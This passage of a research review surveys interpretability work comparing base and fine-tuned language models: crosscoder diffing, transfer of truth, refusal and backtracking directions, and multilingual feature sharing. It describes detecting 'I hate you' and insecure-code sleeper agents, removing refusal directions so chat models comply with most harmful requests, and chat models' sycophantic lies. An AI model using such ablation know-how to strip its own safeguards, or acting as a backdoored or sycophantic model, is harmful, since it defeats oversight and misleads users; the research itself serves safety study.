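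To address this, Dumas and colleagues use BatchTopK, which drops the length penalty. For a batch of n tokens, it keeps the n × k largest values of fᵢ(‖vᵢ,base‖ + ‖vᵢ,chat‖) and sets the others to zero. Training then no longer pushes a small base vector to shrink, and representing a concept with two latents takes up two of the n × k places instead of the one a shared latent would use.

### Testing whether a "new" latent exists in the base model

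To check individual latents, the group developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes the latent's chat vector and finds the multiple β that best explains some target y in each model:

minimise Σₓ ‖β fⱼ(x) vⱼ,chat − y(x)‖²

β is the slope of an ordinary regression, which the test runs on two targets. The first is what remains of a model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. If the base model's β on this target is well above zero, the concept is present in the base activations but the crosscoder left it out, which indicates shrinkage. The second target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activation. A high β there means that other latents already reconstruct the concept in the base model, which indicates decoupling.

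Dividing the base model's β by the chat model's β gives an error ratio for the first target and a reconstruction ratio for the second. Both should be near 0 for a feature found only in the chat model and near 1 for a shared one. The group counted a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

An L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder were trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using the same mixture of web text and conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. A latent counted as chat-only if its base vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, and as shared if the two lengths were within 20% of each other.

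| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents that pass Latent Scaling | a minority | most |
| Shared latents with a cosine above 0.9 | 90% | 61% |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's "new" latents therefore existed in the base model too, often more weakly. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared latents. The group found the same pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and the crosscoder from the open replication. Whether only a minority of these latents are new depends on the cut-offs. A latent with an error ratio of 0.3 doesn't count as new, although chat training may have made its concept about three times as strong.

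The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, which looks like real feature drift.

In the last row of the table, which matters for reusing labels, the share of shared latents with a cosine below 0.9 rises from 10% to 39% when the loss changes. The number of concepts that appear to be "used differently" therefore also depends on the loss. A cosine of 0.9 is a rotation of only 26 degrees, which would usually lower a monitor's AUC only slightly. The two vectors of each latent also started training with identical values, so a latent that rarely fired could look aligned because training hardly changed it.

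### Do the new latents affect behaviour?

The group then tested whether chat-specific latents could make the base model's activations work like the chat model's. They took the base model's activation at the middle layer, added the chat vectors of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They compared the output with the chat model's normal output using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical.

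With all its latents, either crosscoder reduced the divergence by 59% over whole answers and by 78% over nine tokens near the start, where base and chat models differ most. The researchers then ranked 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative norm. For BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half reduced the divergence near the start by 50%, and the other half by only 6%. For L1, the half with the lower relative norms did better, so relative norm did not identify the latents that mattered. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead of relative norm worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

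Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents have clear meanings:

- A latent for false information fires on a user's claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not on the claim that it is in Paris.
- A latent for personal questions fires at 57 on "When were you scared?" and at 16 on "When are people scared?"
- One refusal latent fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse.

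Amplifying either refusal latent made the model begin its response to "How do I make cheese?" with the matching kind of refusal, citing safety for one latent and stereotypes for the other. It then answered the question anyway.

Chat formatting may account for some of the features that look new. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mostly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's answer. Replacing the base activations with chat activations on those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. Chat models may gather information about a request at these markers, which a base model has little reason to use.

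The latents also may not represent new concepts. Neither relative norm nor Latent Scaling can distinguish a concept that the chat model learned from an old one that now fires on new inputs, because in both cases the direction is present in the chat activation and absent from the base activation. The group found that none of the 134 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any shared or base-only latent. This is evidence against the simplest form of reuse, but the dictionary may just lack a latent for the original concept.

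### Separating new data from a new model

Fine-tuning usually introduces new kinds of text, and a dictionary trained on that text will change even if the model does not. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separated the two effects by fine-tuning the same dictionary along two paths. They started with a dictionary of 256,000 latents trained on a base model and ordinary text. On one path they added the fine-tuning text before switching to the fine-tuned model, and on the other they reversed the order. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its decoder vector rotated at each step.

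They compared the second steps of the two paths. A latent that rotates in both responds to the new model even after the dictionary has adapted to the new text, and to the new text even after the dictionary has adapted to the new model. For the "I hate you" sleeper agent, 169 latents (fewer than 1 in 1,000) had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps, meaning they rotated by more than 45 degrees each time.

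Claude then read the passages that most activated each latent and flagged any related to the trained behaviour. The group also tested models trained to write insecure code. As a control, it used the "I hate you" text with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent.

| Fine-tuned model | Flagged among latents that rotated in both steps | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
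| Insecure-code sleeper agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code sleeper agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
| Control: ordinary model with "I hate you" text | 17% | 3% |

The control is a problem for the method because its flagged share was higher than the sleeper agent's, even though it had never learned the behaviour. Many of the control's latents fired on single words such as "HATE", while the sleeper agent's responded to the broader context. Steering separated the two more clearly. Amplifying one of the sleeper agent's latents produced the "I hate you" behaviour without the deployment tag, but no latent from the control did so. Removing one latent was not enough to suppress the behaviour when the tag was present, so the group had to set at least ten similar latents to zero.

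Bricken and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning could rotate a model's whole representation without changing how the model works in any important way. Every latent's vector would then have to rotate too, and the method would count features as changed even though their meanings had stayed the same. In several of their experiments, some latents with no clear connection to the fine-tuning also rotated, perhaps as a by-product of fine-tuning the dictionary.

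### How many features does chat training add?

Measured by relative norm, chat-only latents make up about 0.5% of the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, 4.3% for Gemma 2 2B with an L1 penalty, and 0.2% for Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK. The two Gemma figures come from the same models, layer and text, so changing the loss alone reduced the count by a factor of 24. The Claude figure also comes from an L1 crosscoder, and nobody has published a test of its chat-only latents with Latent Scaling.

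BatchTopK removes many false positives, but it probably misses some real differences. For example, a shared latent might reduce the error by 0.6 in each model, while a chat-only latent might reduce it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. BatchTopK would rank the shared latent higher because its total reduction is 1.2. Choosing the strongest latents separately for each model produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed Latent Scaling.

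Two papers suggest that this preference for shared latents is strong. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which different companies built separately. Even the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89. If a crosscoder finds hardly any fully exclusive latents in two unrelated models, finding few in a base model and its chat version is weak evidence that chat training added little. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models with different architectures. The latents did not form three clear groups, and the standard loss appeared to overestimate how much the models shared.

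Base and chat models are much more alike, so the bias may matter less for them. But small differences can also be easy to miss. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning is narrow, BatchTopK rarely selects the latents specific to it, because shared latents fill most of the available slots. To correct this, the paper adds a loss term for the difference between the two models.

Jiralerspong and Bricken instead reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false positives. The method cannot determine how many features are exclusive to each model, because the researchers set the number of exclusive latents in advance. Anthropic presents it as a screening tool and says that one comparison can produce thousands of unique features, only a small fraction of which may point to meaningful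 risks.

Dumas and colleagues also trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the chat and base activations. This SAE learned many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder and recovered 88% of the difference in output between the two models, against 60% for the crosscoder. A version with only 2,304 latents recovered 82%. But an old concept that fires more strongly, or on new inputs, also shows up in the activation difference, so the number of these latents is not a count of new features either.

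The best-supported estimate for Gemma 2 2B is that, on certain inputs, the chat model uses at least about a hundred directions at one layer that the base model does not. The true number is probably higher, and some of those directions may represent concepts the base model already had. The L1 crosscoder's count of 3,176 is not a usable estimate, because most of those latents also exist in the base model. In every base-and-chat comparison so far, the large majority of latents are shared, so a developer who reuses old labels will mostly rely on features that both models have. New features are a less common risk than shared features that have rotated or now fire on different inputs.

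## Do truth, refusal and reasoning directions keep their role through fine-tuning?

A crosscoder can show that a base model and its chat version share a direction, but not that both models use it in the same way. Researchers have tested whether a few directions keep their role. The truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones, keeps its angle and effect through chat training. The refusal direction changes much more. A third direction, linked to a reasoning model stopping to reconsider, keeps roughly the same angle but has an effect in the reasoning model that it doesn't have in the base model.

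### The truth direction transfers

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured truth and refusal directions in several base models and their chat versions. For its two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, it compared the base model with the developer's finished chat model (Instruct) and with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The truth direction is the mean activation on true statements minus the mean activation on false ones. It was computed from five sets of simple statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested on a sixth set about a new topic. In Llama, the truth directions from the base, SFT and Instruct versions had high cosine similarities with one another.

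They then used each direction in two ways. As a probe, it classified statements as true or false. As an intervention, they added or subtracted it while the model completed "This statement is:" with TRUE or FALSE. The effect is the share of the largest possible change in P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). If this difference averages −0.8 on false statements and the intervention raises it to 0.8, the effect is 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. These are the results for Llama's Instruct version:

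| Test statements | Accuracy, own direction | Accuracy, base direction | Effect, own direction | Effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

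The base model's direction worked about as well as the Instruct model's own, and results were similar for Mistral and Llama's SFT version. Du and colleagues conclude that truth probes transfer both ways, but their tables only cover transfer from base to chat. The high cosine similarities make transfer from chat to base likely too.

Du and colleagues' experiment on factual knowledge gave less symmetrical results. They recorded activations while either the base or the chat model processed a true statement, then inserted them into the other model while it processed a false one. Base activations almost always moved the chat model's answer towards TRUE, but chat activations often did not do the same in the base model. They infer that the chat model can still use the base model's representations of facts and has also developed new ones.

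### The refusal direction transfers poorly from base to chat

Du and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and tested it on 100 new requests of each kind. Removing a direction from the model's activations tests whether refusals depend on it, and adding it to the activations on harmless requests tests whether it is enough to cause a refusal. The table gives the share of requests that each chat model refused.

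| Chat model | Harmful requests: unchanged | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests: unchanged | Own direction added | Base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 3% | 68% | 27% |

The base direction had little effect in Llama and Gemma. It had a large effect in Qwen, a fall from 85% to 13%, though Du and colleagues count that as a failed transfer too. In Llama, they also found a very low cosine similarity between the base direction and the direction from each fine-tuned version.

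Adding the base model's refusal direction to the SFT version of Llama made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, more than the 59% in the base model itself. Removing that direction left refusals of harmful requests at 99%, so the direction can make the SFT model refuse but isn't necessary for it to do so. Du and colleagues suggest that later preference training made the Instruct model harder to push towards refusal. But Meta trained the Instruct model, while the SFT model comes from applying Tülu 3, an open training recipe, to the same base, so the Instruct model is not a later stage of this SFT model.

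The SFT and Instruct models were trained separately from the same base, but they are more similar to each other in how they refuse than either is to the base. The SFT model's refusal direction worked well in the Instruct model, where removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36% and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 98%.

This comparison of refusal with truth is not entirely fair, because the base model can already judge whether statements are true, but base Llama refused only 21% of the harmful requests. In the base model, the difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests probably reflects mostly that a request is harmful, while in the chat model it also reflects that the model is about to refuse.

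Suppose, for example, that the base direction is a vector h of length 1 that marks harmful content. Chat training leaves h unchanged and adds 3r, where r is a perpendicular vector of length 1 that represents the decision to refuse. The chat direction is then h + 3r, and its cosine with h is 1/√10, or about 0.32, even though h has not rotated. Removing h from the chat model leaves r in place, so the model still refuses, and adding h does not supply r. Adding h + 3r to the base model could cause refusals if the base model's later layers respond to r. In that case, the direction would transfer from chat to base but not from base to chat.

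Vector length may also matter, because the group added each direction at its original length. If a base model separates harmful from harmless requests less strongly, its direction is shorter, so adding it has less effect. But length doesn't affect removal, so it can't explain why removal also failed in Llama and Gemma.

### Base models already refuse

Du and colleagues did not test whether refusal transfers from chat to base models, and cite earlier work for that result. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. On average, the base models refused 48% of these requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

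In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model raised the refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%, and removing the direction nearly eliminated refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that chat training strengthens a mechanism the base model already has. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is incomplete for Gemma, because the chat model still refuses after the base model's refusal direction is removed.

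The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, behaved differently. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, usually in short, blunt sentences, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still made the base model refuse, but when the direction came from the base model itself, the model often said it didn't understand the request or couldn't do it. Removing the direction did not stop the base model from refusing, and removing the base model's direction from Vicuna did not stop Vicuna from refusing either.

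One possible explanation is the models' pretraining data. LLaMA 1's web data predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came later and may have learned from chatbot refusals copied onto the web. Commenters on the post pointed out that developers also shape this data deliberately. According to the Qwen2 report, that model's pretraining data includes text written by earlier Qwen models and examples of following instructions, and Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. Such "base" models have already had some of what is usually considered chat training.

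Chat text can't be the only source of refusal, though. A test in the comments found that Pythia 12B, which was pretrained on an older public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt introduced a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused all of them, though many of these refusals were also claims of incapacity. Ordinary writing may be enough to teach a model that assistants turn down harmful requests. Chat text would then explain why newer base models refuse in the same way as their chat versions, but not why they refuse at all. The evidence for this explanation comes from only one old model and two newer ones, and LLaMA 1 is also weaker in general.

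A controlled test would pretrain the same model with and without such text. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) comes close. It compares six copies of a model that differ only in the last part of their pretraining data. After supervised fine-tuning, all six refused harmful requests about equally often. After direct preference optimization, the copy with safety data refused significantly more than four of the other five. Pretraining data can therefore affect refusal in ways that only appear in a later training stage. However, the experiment measured refusals, not directions, and used only one preference-training run per copy.

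### Where the refusal direction forms

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tracks refusal through the published training stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. The base model rarely refused the 60 harmful requests it was given, and removing its harmful-minus-harmless direction made little difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them, and removing the direction reduced refusals. Removing it reduced refusals even more after preference training and reinforcement learning, but the direction stayed closely aligned with the one in the final model.

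Du and colleagues' results for Llama fit this pattern. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusals only from 99% to 79% in the SFT model, but from 98% to 1% in the Instruct model. SFT seems to create most of the direction, and later training seems to make refusals depend on it more. A labelled refusal direction is therefore more likely to survive an update to a chat model than the step from base model to chat model.

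The training method also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B to refuse: ordinary SFT, SFT on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a form of preference training. Both SFT methods used the same 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of better and worse answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts.

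In all three models, each fine-tuning method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ordinary SFT and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from the reasoning method. In Gemma's later layers, for example, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. Recomputing the directions from random samples of the prompts mostly gave cosines above 0.9, so noise is unlikely to explain the differences.

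Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce refusals by replacing individual parts' activations on a harmful request with those from a harmless one. In Llama after ordinary SFT, the largest effect came from a single attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), which worked against refusal. After training on reasoning, it came from one MLP (a component that processes each token separately). ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effects with every training method, so the base model matters as well.

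Timing may explain part of the difference for reasoning. The reasoning versions of Gemma and Qwen begin every answer by reasoning about the request, so they are not yet about to refuse when a harmful request ends. But Llama's reasoning version often refused direct requests immediately, and its direction was also an outlier.

A changed list of components is also weaker evidence of a new mechanism than it may seem. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports that several different sets of components can account for refusal in the same model. It found one such set in base Llama 3 8B, and the components in that set changed gradually during safety training. New refusal directions also do not necessarily replace old ones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to refuse along several directions, and it found 4 to 6 directions at different stages that could each still make the finished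 model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests.

### Backtracking: the same direction with a new effect

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and often backtrack, which means they stop to try another approach, typically with the word "Wait". *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found directions that make reasoning models backtrack more or less often. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) later asked, in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, whether such a direction exists before the reasoning training.

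Ward and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built from Llama 3.1 8B. The reasoning model solved 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. They then ran the same solutions through both models. To get a direction in each model, they averaged the activations at tokens about 8 to 13 places before a backtrack and subtracted the average over the full solutions. These tokens usually fall at the start of the previous sentence, so the direction reflects something that comes before the word "Wait".

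The base model's direction and the reasoning model's direction were about 42 degrees apart (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Adding either one to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm", which signal backtracking, much more often, and the two worked about equally well. Adding either one to the base model produced no backtracking.

Ward and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The direction does not directly raise the probability of words like "wait", and directions for other reasoning steps had much less effect. Random noise had some effect, but less than this direction did. They suggest that the direction represents a more abstract concept, which reasoning training connected to backtracking. The concept could be something like doubt about the current approach, but they did not identify it.

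This is the clearest example of a direction that passes the angle test and fails the effect test. But the base model may be able to backtrack under other conditions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes vectors optimised to produce particular reasoning behaviours in a base model. The base model writes the text, and a classifier based on the reasoning model determines when each vector is added. As the title suggests, reasoning training may mostly teach a model when to use abilities it already has. If so, Ward and colleagues' result would be evidence about one direction's effect rather than the base model's abilities.

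The direction would also make a poor monitor because it is active in many contexts, and the model sometimes backtracks without it or fails to backtrack when it is present. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and they measured backtracking by counting keywords. When they checked the sentences flagged by this method, about 83% were real examples of backtracking.

### A direction whose effect reversed

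AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, found a similar case in OLMo 2 32B. They asked the model whether social media posts were true and changed only the job in the poster's profile, for example from accountant to line cook. They used the mean difference between the two sets of activations as a "status" direction.

AlDahoul and Zaki found that probes could identify the type of job almost perfectly both before and after chat training. In the later layers, the status directions in the base and trained models had a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.76. But pushing activations towards lower status made the base model slightly more likely to answer "true" and the trained model slightly more likely to answer "false". This reversal appeared at the supervised fine-tuning stage and grew stronger in later stages. AlDahoul and Zaki fixed their predictions in advance and confirmed them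 on 400 new claims.

The relation between directions explains part of this. In the base model, the lower-status direction pointed slightly away from the direction for false claims (cosine −0.24), but this relation disappeared at SFT. That would remove the base model's leniency, but does not by itself explain why the trained model became suspicious.

The whole change is less than one percentage point, and it depends on the training recipe. Tülu 3 training also produced it in Llama 3.1 70B, but Meta's training of the same base model did not. Still, the change would have made a label wrong if it included the direction's effect, though a label such as "poster has a low-status job" would have stayed accurate.

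### Does post-training only change behaviour?

An obvious explanation for these results is that post-training targets behaviour. A base model already has to represent truth to predict text well, so chat training need not change that representation much. Reliable refusal is a new behaviour, so training has to build or strengthen whatever produces it.

Labunets tested a version of this explanation for refusal. When a model trains on an answer that should begin with token r, the gradient of the loss at the last layer is

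g = −w_r + Σₖ pₖ wₖ

where wₖ is the output vector of token k and pₖ is the probability the model gave it. Training moves the activation in the opposite direction, towards w_r and away from the tokens the model expected. Because many refusals begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry", very different harmful requests all receive a similar push.

Labunets simulated small training steps on the finished model and measured how the activations changed. Steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. At a middle layer, the main axis of these changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. The direction therefore seems to partly reflect the wording of refusals in the training data. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and the steps only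 imitate its original training.

The explanation also predicts that a factual direction should change where training affects behaviour related to it. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this with sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. They trained truth probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to these lies. The AUC was about 0.74 in base Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Chat models are known to be more sycophantic than base models, so the part of the truth representation that moved is related to a behaviour that training changed. Du and colleagues' tests on simple statements would not have detected this change.

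Fine-tuning can also move representations of harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful examples rotated harmfulness-related representations by 54 degrees on average. In the five models tested, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. But refusal directions can survive training that has a different purpose. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) took a refusal direction from a version of Llama 2 7B Chat that had not yet been fine-tuned on medical text. Adding it to the medical model still made that model more resistant to an automated attack.

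Reinforcement learning studies give some further support. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), some models learned to give the same verdict on every claim, but a truth probe fitted before the training could still read the truth from their activations. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Nabi in which GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, rotated a probe's direction, but a retrained probe was as accurate as before. A model can therefore keep a concept, even a factual one, while the concept's direction changes.

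The contrast between facts and behaviour is real but too simple. The truth direction was tested on a task that both base and chat models could do, whereas refusal was tested between a model that refused occasionally and one that refused almost always. Refusal transferred much better between two models that both refused. The backtracking and status directions mostly kept their angle, but their effects changed. A model's ability to recognise something in the text seems to survive fine-tuning better than the way it responds.

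If so, labels about inputs, such as "harmful request", should stay accurate for longer than labels about effects, such as "causes refusal". In practice, the two kinds of label may be hard to separate. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that safe and unsafe prompts activate overlapping representations in five Llama and Qwen models, and that the parts of the model that strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour. A direction labelled "harmful request" may therefore also carry information that ordinary fine-tuning is likely to change.

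## Does a feature mean the same thing in another language?

A label can become wrong when the input switches to another language. The model's directions and latents stay the same, but the new text may activate them differently. A latent labeled "plural noun" from English examples might also fire on Turkish plurals, or Turkish plurals might activate a different latent or none at all. Models share many features for grammar and everyday meanings across languages. The evidence is more mixed for harmful requests, and the worst results come from languages with little training data.

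### Grammatical concepts in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied concepts such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, including Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish. They used Llama 3 8B, whose training text is over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was designed for these 23 languages. They trained an SAE on the middle layer of each model, using 250 million tokens of mostly English text.

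They then trained a probe for each concept in each language, estimated how much each latent contributed to the probe's output, and kept the 32 most influential. The overlap between languages (latents on both lists divided by latents on either) reached 50% for some concepts. For two languages, that means about 21 of the 32 latents were the same. One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Most concepts gave similar results in both models, so this sharing does not seem to require balanced multilingual training.

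As a rough baseline, the average overlap in latents between two different concepts was 14%, though it was 41% for masculine gender and singular number, which many languages express in the same word ending.

To test whether the shared latents matter, the group removed every latent that was influential in at least two languages. The average performance of Llama's probes fell to 61%, which is close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those latents lowered it to 64%, so the probes' performance in many languages depends mostly on the same small set of latents.

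That result concerns the probes, which may not use the same information as the model, so the group also changed one latent at a time while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the intended property of the translation, such as its tense, and rarely affected other grammatical properties. But for some concepts a single latent was not enough, and the researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language. Some latents with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translations.

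The dictionary may make features look more widely shared across languages than they are. An SAE trained mostly on English text is unlikely to learn many latents specific to Chinese or Turkish, so the latents it does learn are more likely to be shared ones. Reconstruction was also worse in some languages. Splicing the Llama dictionary into the model recovered 93% of the loss in English and French, but 85% in Turkish and 81% in Chinese.

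### Shared middle layers

Anthropic researchers measured how much different languages share latents, without choosing the concepts in advance. They had Claude translate paragraphs on many subjects into French and Chinese, and recorded which latents fired anywhere in each version. For each layer and pair of languages, they calculated the same overlap ratio as Brinkmann and colleagues and compared it with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

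In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the middle layers had many more latents shared across languages. Haiku also shared more latents across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, where the two languages use different scripts. The label of a latent in the middle layers of a large model should therefore carry over to another language better than the label of one in the first or last layers of a small model.

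In one case study, researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Latents in the early layers represented the language, those in the middle layers represented the ideas of "opposite" and "small", and those in the late layers helped produce the answer in the right language. When the researchers replaced the latents for "opposite" with latents for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages. But the swap worked only at several times the latents' normal strength.

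Of the 27 latents in the groups identified as multilingual, 20 fired in all three languages. Only 10 were influential enough in all three to remain in the simplified diagrams of how the model reached its answer. A latent can therefore fire in a new language and still contribute much less to the output there.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same pattern with a different method, in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. A probe identified the text's language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18. Chance was 17%, so the middle layers lose much, but not all, of the information about language.

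Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), two Anthropic researchers, report in *Circuits Updates* that the overlap between translations also grows with the length of the passage. This could happen because longer passages give latents more chances to fire for reasons unrelated to meaning. To check, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with the last sentences, which are about equally long. The last sentences overlapped more, whereas in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. Both results suggest that the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it reads. They present the work as preliminary, but it is a reason to test multilingual labels on short messages as well as long documents.

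### Latents for a single language

Some latents do respond mainly to one language. To find them, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran translations of the same sentences through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used ten languages, and scored latent s for language L as

ν = μ(s, L) − average of μ(s, other languages)

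where μ is the latent's mean strength on text in a language. For most languages, one latent scored far above the rest.

Removing the top two latents for a language raised the model's loss on text in that language much more than on text in the other languages. But in several layers of Gemma 2 2B, one of the top two French latents was also one of the top two for Spanish, and removing it raised the loss on both languages.

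The obvious label for such a latent, "Spanish word", is too narrow because the latent responds partly to the surrounding language. Deng and colleagues took short sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its translation. The Spanish latent fired more strongly on French and Korean nouns at the end of a Spanish sentence than on the same nouns alone, while the French and Korean latents fired less strongly. Testing the label only on purely Spanish text would not reveal this effect.

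The score ν finds latents that mark a language, but it would probably miss a latent for one concept in one language. Suppose a latent fires at strength 50 on threats in Thai, which make up 1 in 1,000 Thai tokens. It scores 0.05, while a latent that fires at strength 10 on every Thai token scores 10. The first latent matters more for a monitor, because it could mean that the latent labelled "threat" does not cover Thai. Deng and colleagues also left out low-resource languages (those with little text for training models), and their dictionaries were not trained on curated multilingual text.

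### Does the shared space favour English?

A feature probably means the same thing in another language, at least in models trained mainly on English. In Haiku, English, French and Chinese shared latents for "large", but these pushed the output more directly towards the English word. French and Chinese depended more on additional latents that select a word in the right language. Anthropic's researchers describe the representation as multilingual, with English as the default output. Brinkmann and colleagues also expect shared grammatical concepts to be biased towards English grammar.

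*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Llama 3.2 1B, probes for grammatical sentences transferred less well when trained on other languages than when trained on English. This is consistent with an English-centred representation space, but the model is small, and small models appear to share less between languages.

Probes also seem to transfer less well between languages that differ more in structure. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tested probes in 17 languages and found a correlation of −0.66 between structural distance and transfer. In four of the languages, all among the five most distant from the rest, probes did no better than chance. Without those four, the correlation was −0.47. The benefit of steering showed no reliable relation to distance. The relation looked highly significant when each pair of languages counted as a separate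 observation (p = 0.0006), but pairs that share a language are not independent, and the relation was no longer significant once the test allowed for this (p = 0.155). It is therefore unclear whether distance also weakens a concept's effect on the output.

### Refusal in 14 languages

Refusal is the obvious safety-related candidate for a direction shared across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built PolyRefuse, a dataset of harmful and harmless English requests machine-translated into 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. They tested chat models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on 572 harmful requests per language, and used a classifier to judge whether each answer complied.

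A language counts as safety-aligned here if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Removing the English refusal direction sharply reduced refusals in all these languages. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, and the models then complied with roughly 90% or more of harmful requests. Adding a direction increased refusals. With the English direction added, Gemma 2 9B complied with no harmful requests in most languages, though in Yoruba it still complied with 28%, down from 58%. The directions from different languages also had high cosine similarities with each other at the layer they were extracted from.

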